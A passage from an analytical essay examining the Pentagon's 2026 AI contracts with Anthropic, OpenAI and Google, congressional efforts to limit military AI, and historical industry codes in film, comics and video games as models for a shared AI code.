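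The clause still has gaps. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that it adds nothing to those laws. It also covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. If analysts searched foreign communications and collected Americans' messages along the way, the Pentagon could say that it had kept its promise. Warren asked whether the contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

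The weapons clause is weaker because it adds little to the Pentagon's existing limits on itself. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US law bans autonomous weapons, so the clause depends on the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09. As The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out, that directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

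The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive. On 5 June, Trump told it to produce an updated version within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they later change, but the published text does not make this obvious. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control. The unpublished part of the contract may be clearer.

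OpenAI also relies on its technical safeguards. It argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only deployment rules out. The Decoder counters that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a server, with no person involved. Classifiers might catch this, and they give OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic, whose military restrictions Judge Lin found to be purely contractual.

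Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, made a broader defence, arguing that critics who distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts cannot also trust that it would have honoured Anthropic's contract. This is a fair warning about relying on contracts, but it overlooks a difference in drafting. If a contract bans a use outright, the developer only has to show that the use took place. If it bans the use only where the law does, the developer must also win an argument about the law, and the government usually acts on its own reading first. Asked whether he worried about such disputes, Altman answered, "Yes, I am," and said OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to.

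### Google's terms

Google claims the same limits. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson describing a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google's contract says only that its models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, explains that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

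The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is vague too. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says it need not mean that a person is involved between the time a target is identified and the order to fire.

Google gave up more control over its technical safeguards than OpenAI did. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Google would also struggle to notice misuse, because it cannot see the prompts or answers on the Pentagon's isolated classified networks, as The Next Web reported.

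| | Anthropic's demand | OpenAI, as amended | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance, including bulk collection of public data | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Ban where law or policy already requires human control | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight |
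| Technical safeguards | None that could enforce the bans | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them on request |

Judging by the published and leaked wording, each successive contract had weaker terms. Anthropic's exclusion probably contributed to this. Nolan reports that Google could defend its deal by saying that others had accepted the same standard, and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. But a shared code might not have held Google to stricter terms, because Google had dropped its public pledge on weapons a year earlier and might have signed a permissive contract whatever Anthropic and OpenAI did.

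Altman asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic, which suggests that OpenAI was not just undercutting a competitor. If the Pentagon had offered those terms to every lab, and all the labs had insisted on at least those terms, the labs would have had a common minimum without writing a code themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said xAI and OpenAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". He said this before the 2 March amendment, so his remark cannot show that Anthropic was ever offered the stronger surveillance clause. Google's later terms were looser than OpenAI's. The labs had not promised each other to refuse weaker terms, so the Pentagon was free to negotiate a different limit with each of them.

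### Employees who wanted a united front

Staff at the rival companies pushed for coordination before their employers signed. The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees grew from about 200 signatures to nearly 900. The signatories asked their executives to put aside their differences and "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

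On 9 March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* gives the number of signatories as 37. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. They signed in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*), so the brief did not commit either company to anything.

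At Google, more than 100 employees urged Dean to refuse any military deal that crossed the two lines, and about 600 wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. Staff learned of the deal from the press within hours of the letter to Pichai.

Employees had been more successful in 2018, when protests led Google to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. But Palantir and other contractors, including Anthropic until recently, took over the work. Supporters of a joint refusal want to avoid this outcome, in which one company withdraws and the Pentagon still gets the technology.

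### The argument for refusing together

Supporters of a joint refusal say frontier models are so scarce that a handful of refusals could leave the Pentagon without a good substitute. The Decoder argues that OpenAI and Google should have joined Anthropic in drawing the same lines. xAI would probably have stayed out, but in The Decoder's view it did not have the best technology. By signing alone, OpenAI weakened the whole industry's bargaining position.

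The labs had the most leverage in the last week of February. Only Claude was running on classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Pentagon officials had Grok but did not see it as a full alternative. In the earlier formula, *s* was still well below *v*. OpenAI's agreement raised *s*, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers. A similar refusal now would require several companies to withdraw from contracts they have signed, which is much harder than declining to sign.

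The week's events also tested the employees' belief that the Pentagon could divide the companies only while none of them knew where the others stood. After Altman's memo reached the press, everyone knew that OpenAI claimed the same limits as Anthropic, yet OpenAI signed about a day later. Openness about general principles was evidently not enough to keep the companies united, though OpenAI says its contract protects those limits better than Anthropic's did.

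Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all have claimed to comply with a shared code that merely opposed "mass surveillance and autonomous weapons", even though their three contracts were very different. To prevent this, the code would need to set contract wording that specifies whether purchased data counts as surveillance, whether a human must approve each attack, and whether members may switch off safeguards when a customer asks.

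A shared code would also need to cover more than the best-known AI laboratories, because several of the eight companies are mainly cloud or chip suppliers. Whether competitors may lawfully agree to refuse a customer is a separate question of antitrust law.

### Should companies limit an elected government?

The objection to a joint refusal is that a few private firms would be deciding what a democracy's military may do within the law. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are unelected, unlike the president and the members of Congress, who fund and oversee the armed forces. Altman made a related point after his own deal, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Even The Decoder, which favoured a collective refusal, called it a fair question whether companies should have that kind of veto.

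This objection is stronger against a joint refusal than it was against Anthropic. Anthropic was only declining to sell one product on certain terms, and the Pentagon could still buy from xAI or OpenAI. If every capable supplier refused, the government would have to build its own technology or compel the firms to supply it. A more effective code would therefore come closer to giving suppliers a veto.

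One partial defense of a joint refusal is that the executive branch is only part of an elected government. Warren complains that Congress has not seen the terms under which the Pentagon uses these models. A published code would at least show voters and legislators which uses the companies refuse. It could also lapse when Congress legislates on the same subject, so that companies only fill the gap until then. But a code without an expiry date, or one that members kept after Congress had permitted a use, would be much harder to defend.

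A common reply to both sides is that Congress should write the limits. Unlike a code, a statute would apply to every supplier, including xAI, so no company could win a contract by accepting less. It would also raise no antitrust problem and would not require companies to have a veto. It would work through existing contracts, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer lawful. However, it would not fully settle who interprets the limits, because the Pentagon's lawyers would still make the first judgement, often in secret.

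### What Congress has done

At the end of April, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. Several Democrats introduced bills over the following weeks, and the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, became the most promising way to pass such limits.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its version. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which closely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would turn the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have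 to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would track failures and near misses, and nobody could use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who had pushed for a clause on human responsibility for lethal force, and Senator Elissa Slotkin both voted against the wider bill. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) still lists the inclusion of her AI Guardrails Act as a success, because it would set the first limits on the Pentagon's use of AI.

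These rules would be useful, but they differ from Anthropic's two restrictions. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It wants people to be able to supervise such weapons but does not seek to ban fully autonomous ones. It would also give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the competing Democratic bills. Congress is therefore furthest from acting on surveillance, where Anthropic's case relied most on the law being out of date.

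The weapons rules would strengthen OpenAI's contract, which has a clause that applies wherever law or policy requires human control. A statute would make that requirement more secure than a directive, which the Pentagon can revise by itself.

In July, the full House passed its version of the defence bill, which would renew the Defense Production Act through 2031 (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The final law could therefore limit the Pentagon's use of AI while renewing a statute that Hegseth threatened to use against a company that refused the Pentagon's terms. Some senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, September 2026).

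In mid-October, the Senate still had only its committee's version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits in the final law. Congress had not finished the bill in early December.

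### How the labs' own policies have moved

Developers were loosening their policies before Hegseth made any threats. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses. It kept a ban on developing weapons and said the change made room for national security work such as cybersecurity. By February 2026, the military had ChatGPT on its unclassified systems, and OpenAI was taking part in a Pentagon drone contest. Its role was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions and did not include controlling drones or selecting targets.

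After the Maven protests, Google adopted AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Google still withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later, it agreed to supply a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose. Google remained unwilling to build some weapons technology itself, but it gave up the power to stop the Pentagon from using Gemini in similar work.

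Anthropic's change concerned a safety standard rather than a use restriction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a looser one. In the new version, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous.

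Critics noticed that Anthropic changed its policy on when it pauses training on the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. To them, Anthropic seemed to be giving way on safety while presenting itself as the company that would not. Anthropic's side said the two matters were unrelated. The evidence that the Pentagon caused the change is thin. In the undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses", which has nothing to do with pausing training, and Anthropic publicly refused that demand two days later. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, is the better explanation. It also supports the case for shared standards, since Anthropic was saying that it could not keep a burdensome promise that its rivals had not made.

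Seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had already made voluntary commitments together in July 2023. They promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect model files from theft. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but there were no penalties for breaking them, and no regulator is responsible for checking whether the companies still keep them. More companies joined later, but xAI never did. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended much of the federal policy built around the commitments but did not formally cancel them. Anthropic removed them from its website soon afterwards and, when outsiders noticed, said it still stood by them.

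## Film, comics and video game codes written to avoid censorship

Like the broadcasters, American film studios, comic book publishers and video game makers wrote their codes while legislators were threatening to control what they sold. Unlike the AI companies' commitments to the White House, these codes had penalties and staff to apply them. Because the legislators wanted to add restrictions rather than remove them, the codes are most useful here as evidence of how firms get competitors to comply, what legislators do after a code is adopted, and who else makes requests of the staff who run it.

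### Film studios without free speech rights

When the studios wrote their code, American law did not treat films as protected speech. Ohio's board of censors reviewed every film before cinemas could show it and approved only those of a "moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". A distributor, the Mutual Film Corporation, sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, Justice McKenna (1915) accepted that films could carry ideas, but said that circuses could too. He called showing films "a business pure and simple", and he thought their appeal to mixed audiences, including children, gave them a special power for evil. He was interpreting Ohio's constitution, but states and cities relied on the case as permission to censor until 1952.

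The Ohio law also allowed for a "censor congress", in which boards from several states could jointly approve films for Ohio. No such congress existed, as McKenna noted, but the studios later built something close to one.

Every new censorship board meant another set of cuts to films, and 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills in 1922, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*. That year the studios formed a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. Hays offered self-regulation as the alternative to new laws. The association's *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) listed subjects for films to avoid, including ridicule of the clergy, sexual relationships between black and white people, and "willful offense to any nation".

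The association's *Motion Picture Production Code* (1930) turned the list into a fuller set of rules. Clergymen could not be comic characters or villains, and a film could show a hanging only within "careful limits of good taste". A section headed "National Feelings" required films to represent other countries' history, institutions and people "fairly", but the Code did not define fairness.

For four years the studios often ignored the Code. A studio that disliked a decision could appeal to a jury of producers from other studios, who usually sided with it because they knew their own films might come up next. Their shared fear of new laws did not make the jurors stricter, because each of them gained more from a lenient jury.

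### How the studios made the Code binding

Two threats changed this in 1933 and 1934. Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, which threatened to boycott offensive films. The federal government was writing codes of fair competition for whole industries under a New Deal law, and scheduled hearings on the film business. The studios ran their industry as a cartel, so they had more than film content to worry about at the hearings. In *Competition over Collaboration*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Jerome Christensen credits the studios' response with averting federal intervention and delaying an antitrust case.

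That response was a new enforcement office, the Production Code Administration, under Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman. The studios abolished the producers' jury. They agreed not to release or show a film without the office's certificate, and set a $25,000 fine for violations.

The main penalty for releasing a film without a certificate was losing access to cinemas. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court later found that the five largest studios had an interest in only about 17 percent of American cinemas, but were affiliated with at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. First-run cinemas showed new films first and earned much of the money. An independent producer could lawfully make a film without a certificate, but would struggle to recover its cost. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (1934) wrote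 in a pamphlet that American films followed the Code "with few exceptions", as did most foreign films shown in American cinemas.

Breen's staff read scripts before filming began, when changes were cheap. Some of this was formally only advice. Under the Code's resolution on interpretation, which Film Daily (1945) reprinted, the association was to help with stories "when requested by production managers". But a studio that ignored the advice risked making a film it could not show.

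The advice also went beyond the Code. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* quotes an August 1939 letter in which Breen cleared a script for a remake of *The Front Page*. Breen wrote that, with a few exceptions, the script met the Code and seemed unlikely to cause "difficulty at the hands of political censor boards". One exception was something British censors would not approve. The office was supposed to make government censors unnecessary, but part of its work was to predict what they would cut and get the studios to cut it first.

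### The German consul and "The Mad Dog of Europe"

The office took account of every censor's objections, so it was useful to anyone who had objections to a film. In June 1932, before Hitler took power, Germany decreed that it could refuse import permits to any producer who kept distributing films "detrimental to German prestige" anywhere in the world. A dispute over one film could now threaten a studio's whole German business. From 1933, the German consul in Los Angeles, Georg Gyssling, used the decree against films still in production.

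His first target was *Captured!*, a Warner Bros. film about prisoners of war. Warner agreed to make cuts, then released the film in the United States with many of the disputed scenes intact. Germany blocked the film and the studio's musical *42nd Street*. Warner closed its German operations in the summer of 1934.

*The Mad Dog of Europe* was never made. Herman Mankiewicz, who later co-wrote *Citizen Kane*, developed the story in 1933, about a Jewish family destroyed by Nazi persecution. Sam Jaffe tried to produce it, followed by an agent named Al Rosen. The historian Ben Urwand said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Collaboration* that Gyssling went around Hollywood warning that the studios would lose the German market if anyone made the film.

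Hays then passed the warning on to the producers, telling them that they were "endangering the business of the major Hollywood studios", according to Urwand's book, as quoted in the Catholic League's *Hollywood and Hitler*. Rosen also said he had heard that Gyssling had asked Hays's organisation to stop him. In a critique of the script, Breen predicted that audiences would take an anti-Hitler film for Jewish propaganda and blame the entire industry for the work of "a mere handful".

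The best-known evidence comes from a copyright suit that Rosen lost. Rosen testified that Louis B. Mayer, the head of MGM, told him in 1933 that "we have terrific income in Germany", that "I represent the picture industry here in Hollywood" and that "this picture will never be made". Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *Rosen v. Loew's, Inc*, did not decide whether the conversation took place. He wrote that it was natural, "whether or not it was commendable", for a studio with German business to turn the script down.

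The film also failed for reasons other than German pressure. The Anti-Defamation League, a leading Jewish organisation, opposed it, fearing that it would increase antisemitism in America, and Christensen notes that almost everyone who read the script thought it would make a bad film. But neither objection explains Hays's warning, which was about the German market.

The warning shows how a central body extended Gyssling's power. He could threaten MGM directly because it sold films in Germany, but Rosen had no German business to lose. The trade association had members who did, and it had influence over the cinemas, financiers and stars that Rosen needed, so Gyssling could put pressure on Rosen by threatening those members.

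### When the office did not give way

The office did not always do what Gyssling wanted. In 1936 a small company made *I Was a Captive of Nazi Germany*, based on an American woman's arrest there. Motion Picture Herald's *New German Film Edict Applied to American Picture at Source* (1936) gives the producer's account. Gyssling wrote to the star, Isobel Steele, and called German members of the cast to the consulate to warn them of the consequences. Some quit, and others stayed only after the producer promised to leave their names off the film. Gyssling also asked the trade association to stop the production, without success. The producer's representatives said Breen's office had approved the film, but the association said only that it was considering the matter.

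Chicago's censor board, a government body, did block the film. It refused a permit, saying that German residents might demonstrate. The Code had not replaced government censors there, even 14 years after Hays offered it, or something like it, as a substitute. Without code offices, Gyssling could still have put pressure on individual actors.

Three years later Breen approved *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, the first openly anti-Nazi film from a major studio. Warner Bros.'s *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* (2019), the studio's own history of the film, says that he approved it over Gyssling's objections, mainly because the script followed events that anyone could check. A spy trial in New York had established most of them. John Wexley, one of the film's writers, similarly told Sandeen (*Anti-Nazi Sentiment in Film*) that he persuaded Breen by pointing to the trial and to Germany's takeover of Austria.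 Breen's approval then helped persuade Jack Warner to start filming.

The rule required only "fair" treatment, so a court record could get an anti-Nazi film approved. But the same wording had let Breen object to earlier films that had no court record to support them, and Wexley needed a federal prosecution to win the argument.

### How far did the cooperation go?

Two historians published rival accounts in 2013. In *The Collaboration*, Urwand argues that the studios bargained with Hitler's government, cutting films as Gyssling asked and dropping projects that attacked the Nazis in return for keeping their access to Germany. He says Gyssling was involved in about 20 productions, and that cuts often applied worldwide. According to Harvard Magazine's *Collaboration between Hitler and Hollywood Documented by Harvard's Urwand* (2013), he also says the studio heads jointly boycotted *The Mad Dog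 of Europe* and agreed to fire most of their Jewish salesmen in Germany.

Thomas Doherty's *Hollywood and Hitler* gives much the same account of what reached the screen but explains it differently. Doherty called Urwand's charges slanderous, arguing that the industry had struggled to warn Americans about the Nazis and that Urwand judged the 1930s by what people learned later. On Doherty's evidence, the most insistent demands came from Breen, not Gyssling. The Nation's *Hollywood, Hitler and Harvard* reports that Breen sometimes acted on Gyssling's letters but "more often he acted on his own", citing the clause on fairness to other nations. The studios also made cuts for the British, French and Japanese, for temperance and women's groups, and for censorship boards from Chicago to Kansas City.

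Much of the quarrel was about the word "collaboration", which Urwand took from the German *Zusammenarbeit* in studio correspondence. According to The Forward's *Hitler’s Willing Hollywood Collaborators*, "cooperation" is a better translation. Christensen agrees that no pact existed, and points out that the studios did not act as one. Universal, Columbia, RKO and Warner had left Germany by mid-1934, and United Artists had effectively stopped dealing there. Only MGM, Paramount and Fox stayed until 1940.

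By 1934 the studios had given Breen a power over their films that they could not easily take back. Urwand reasonably replies that the studios were responsible for what Breen's office did under the Code, because they had created it and could have replaced him. The Nation doubts that Jewish studio heads could have fired a prominent Catholic for blocking films sympathetic to Jews, and that doubt seems justified. Breen's own views made this worse. In a 1932 letter that The Forward quotes, he called the Jews of Hollywood "the scum of the scum of the earth".

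Doherty's account is the better supported of the two, and the more worrying for anyone designing a shared code. Breen mostly acted without orders, which is harder for a newspaper to expose than a code office obeying a foreign consul. He guessed what might offend people in Berlin, London or Kansas City and had it removed, even for companies that no longer sold anything in Germany. The Code was not the only reason for Hollywood's silence, since most Americans wanted to stay out of European affairs and isolationists in Congress were watching the studios for propaganda. But it gave timid executives who were already inclined to stay silent a respectable reason to do so.

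The American government found Breen's office useful too, once the country entered the war. According to *Regulating the Screen*, his staff oversaw the moral content of films and the Office of War Information the political content, and together they regulated films more tightly than at any other time in American history.

### The end of the Production Code

The Code outlasted the first serious attempts to defy it. When the association moved to withdraw its seal from Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* over the film's advertising, Hughes went to court. Variety (1946) reported that Judge Hand refused to block the withdrawal, which left the private association free to decide what to approve.

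Two Supreme Court rulings then weakened the Code. After the *Paramount* decision of 1948, the big studios had to sell their cinemas, and the new owners could show what they liked. In 1952, in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson*, the Court overruled *Mutual Film* and gave films free speech protection, which greatly reduced the threat of government censorship behind the Code. A year later United Artists released a comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, without a seal, and it made money. The industry loosened the Code in 1966 and replaced it with age ratings in November 1968.

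During the 34 years when the Production Code was strictly enforced, Congress passed no film censorship law, and no more states set up lasting censorship boards. Existing boards kept working, some into the 1960s and Maryland's until 1981. So the Code probably helped stop censorship from spreading, but judges did far more to end it. In exchange, filmmakers gave up much material that adults in most of the country could lawfully have watched.

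### The Comics Code

Comics publishers were in a stronger legal position than the studios had been. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against magazines filled with stories of bloodshed and crime. Comics were also printed matter, so a federal ban would probably have failed in court, but the publishers still adopted a very strict code.

Parents, churches and the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham raised the alarm about comics. Wertham's book *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) blamed them for juvenile delinquency. Carol Tilley, who read his case files after they opened in 2010, found that he had altered and combined his patients' stories. A Senate subcommittee on delinquency held televised hearings in New York in April and June 1954. William Gaines, who published *Tales from the Crypt* and other horror titles at EC Comics, volunteered to testify. When Senator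 Estes Kefauver held up a cover that showed a man with an axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether Gaines thought it was in good taste, Gaines said that it was, for a horror comic.

Gaines had wanted the publishers to join forces against the campaign. They did, but used their new body, the Comics Magazine Association of America, to write a code that banned most of what he sold. It barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, and vampires, ghouls and werewolves from stories. Good had to defeat evil every time, and no story could create disrespect for policemen, judges or government officials, a rule that had little to do with protecting children from frightening stories. Several of the publishers who voted for the code sold romance, humour or superheroes, so they lost little, while Gaines's company, a successful competitor, lost its main line.

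The association hired a New York magistrate, Charles Murphy, to run the code. His staff checked pages before printing and awarded a seal for the cover. The seal mattered because many wholesalers feared local boycotts and refused to carry comics without it. Some sent Gaines's bundles back unopened. Gaines dropped his horror and crime titles in 1954, tried milder ones, and reluctantly joined the association.

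Dell, the largest comics publisher, never signed the Comics Code. It said its own standards were higher, and it had no trouble with wholesalers because nobody feared its comics, which featured Disney and other children's characters. An AI developer that stayed out of a code on military use would instead do well because the Pentagon would prefer a supplier not bound by the code's restrictions.

Murphy went beyond the text of the code. In 1955 Gaines submitted a reprint of "Judgment Day", in which an astronaut refuses to admit a planet of robots to a galactic republic because the orange robots oppress the blue ones. In the last panel the astronaut takes off his helmet, and he is black. Gaines and his editor, Al Feldstein, later said that Murphy had said the astronaut could not be black. No rule in the code supported this, and one rule forbade attacks on racial groups. Gaines threatened to go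 to the press, then printed the story unchanged in the last comic book EC published. The company survived on *Mad*, which the code did not cover because Gaines had already turned it into a magazine.

The subcommittee's 1955 report rejected federal censorship and left the matter to the industry, as the publishers wanted. However, the free press objection was strong enough that the senators might have reached the same conclusion without a code. The code did not prevent state and local laws. New York passed a law on the sale of comics in 1955, and Los Angeles County banned the sale of crime comics to children until a lawsuit led California's Supreme Court to strike down the ban in 1959.

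The number of comic titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to 250 in 1956, according to *The Ten-Cent Plague*, David Hajdu's history of the campaign against comics. Television and trouble among the distributors account for part of the decline, so it is uncertain how much the code contributed. The surviving titles were written for children, and American newsstand comics stayed that way for most of two decades.

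### The Spider-Man drug story

Around 1970 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare wrote to Stan Lee, the editor at Marvel Comics, asking him to publish a story about the dangers of drugs. Lee wrote one for three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man*, dated May to July 1971, in which Spider-Man's friend Harry Osborn becomes dependent on pills. The code's administrators refused the issues their seal because they treated drugs as a forbidden subject, even in a story that condemned drug use.

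Marvel's publisher, Martin Goodman, printed the three issues without the seal. Newsstands carried them, they sold well, and the association took no effective action. That year it revised the code to allow drug stories if they showed addiction as a "vicious habit".

Marvel's case is the closest parallel in the history of these three codes to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developers, because part of the government wanted a shared rule relaxed and a leading member was willing to go along. No one threatened Marvel. A polite letter was enough to end the rule within months, because the publisher agreed with the request and retailers no longer cared much about the seal. The rule was also a bad one, which made it easy to break. A member that broke a restriction on mass surveillance would face more criticism than Marvel did, but with a contract at stake it would also have much more to gain.

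The code slowly lost influence after that. Specialist comic shops, which bought directly from publishers and did not require a seal, took over most sales in the 1980s. Marvel left the code in 2001, and the last two large publishers, DC and Archie, dropped it in 2011.

### Video game ratings

The video game companies chose to label content rather than ban it. Their crisis began with *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's heart. Nintendo's content rules did not allow the blood, so its 1993 home version replaced it with something that looked like sweat. Sega let players unlock the blood with a code, and its version outsold Nintendo's. Nintendo had lost customers to a rival that did not share its restriction.

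Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on violent games on 9 December 1993. At the hearings, executives from Nintendo and Sega attacked each other's standards. Lieberman then introduced a bill to set up a federal ratings commission unless the industry produced a credible system within a year. The companies formed a trade association, which launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994.

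The Entertainment Software Rating Board rates games but does not forbid content. A publisher describes all the relevant content in a game and submits footage. Trained raters then assign an age category, such as Teen or Mature (for 17 and over), and briefly describe the reasons. The board can fine a publisher that hides relevant content. In 2005 it changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* from Mature to Adults Only because players had found a disabled sex scene in the game's files. Large retailers stopped selling the game until the publisher issued a new version.

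Once a label was in place, Nintendo stopped holding out against gore and released *Mortal Kombat II* in 1994 with the blood included. The rating gave parents better information, but it also gave the strictest company an excuse to sell what its rival was selling. A shared disclosure rule might likewise give stricter AI developers an excuse to loosen their use restrictions instead of helping to preserve them.

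The strictest label can still work as a ban. Console makers do not allow Adults Only games on their machines, and most big shops refuse to stock them. When *Manhunt 2* received that rating in 2007, its publisher cut the game until it qualified as Mature. But the threshold for an Adults Only rating is high, and publishers have sold adults many games that Breen or Murphy would have rejected.

### Federal checks on the shops

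At first the ratings did little to stop children from buying violent games. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how companies marketed violent entertainment. The commission sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy games rated Mature, and in 2000, 85 percent succeeded. The commission published the result and kept repeating the test, and retailers began to train cashiers and check ages. The share of teenagers who succeeded fell to 42 percent in 2006, 20 percent in 2009 and 13 percent in early 2011.

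The commission tested other industries in the same way, so the game companies could compare their results with those of other industries as well as track them over time. In 2009, a fifth of the teenagers were able to buy a Mature game, while 28 percent could buy a ticket to an R-rated film and 72 percent could buy a CD with a parental warning. Neither Breen nor Murphy had figures like these. There is plenty of evidence about what the administrators of both codes cut, but no outsider had measured whether the rules did what the industry had promised.

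### The Supreme Court and the California law

Several states acted without waiting for the numbers to improve. In 2005, California passed a law that banned the sale or rental of violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued, and the law never took effect. The Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* on 27 June 2011.

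Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Court rests mainly on free speech. He wrote that games communicate ideas, as books and plays do, and that American law had never treated violence as a category of speech that states may keep from children. California therefore needed a compelling reason for its law, and the law had to fit that reason closely. The state could not show that violent games cause harm, and it had not restricted other violent entertainment. Scalia compared the case to earlier panics, including those over comics and films. The Court had allowed film censorship in *Mutual Film* and later rejected it.

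Scalia discussed the ratings when he considered whether parents needed the state's help. He described the ESRB system and cited the FTC's 2009 report, which found that the game industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature products from children. He concluded that filling the "modest gap" that remained could hardly be a compelling state interest.

Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed, using the same report. He wrote that a fifth of the teenagers had still managed to buy the games, and nearly half had at one large national chain. He also expected the ruling to reduce the industry's incentive to police its shops. Scalia answered that no rule gets full compliance, and cited a study in which about 18 percent of retailers sold alcohol to underage customers, which is a crime. Breyer's prediction was reasonable, but it did not come true in the FTC's next survey, published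 in 2013, which again found that 13 percent of teenagers could buy the games.

California would probably have lost on the causation evidence alone, and lower courts had already struck down similar laws in Illinois, Michigan and elsewhere. The ESRB's record was an additional reason for the industry's victory, and it mattered because the figures came from a federal agency with no stake in the industry's success.

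### Which features protected the industries

Free speech law protected these industries more than their codes did. The film boards lost their legal basis in 1952, and courts struck down the Los Angeles comics ban in 1959 and California's game law in 2011. Each time, judges applied constitutional rights that no industry code had created. The codes gave legislators a reason to wait in 1934, 1955 and 1994. The studios needed that time most because they had no such rights when they started. AI developers are partly protected, since Judge Lin's free speech ruling covered Anthropic's public criticism but not its contract terms.

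The outside measurements also helped the game companies, because a court or legislature has little reason to believe an industry's own claim that its members behave well. An AI code could use outside measurement without copying anything else from the game companies. If an independent body had counted how often any developer's restrictions blocked a lawful request, and recorded how long each case took to resolve, there would have been evidence for or against Emil Michael's fear of interrupted operations.

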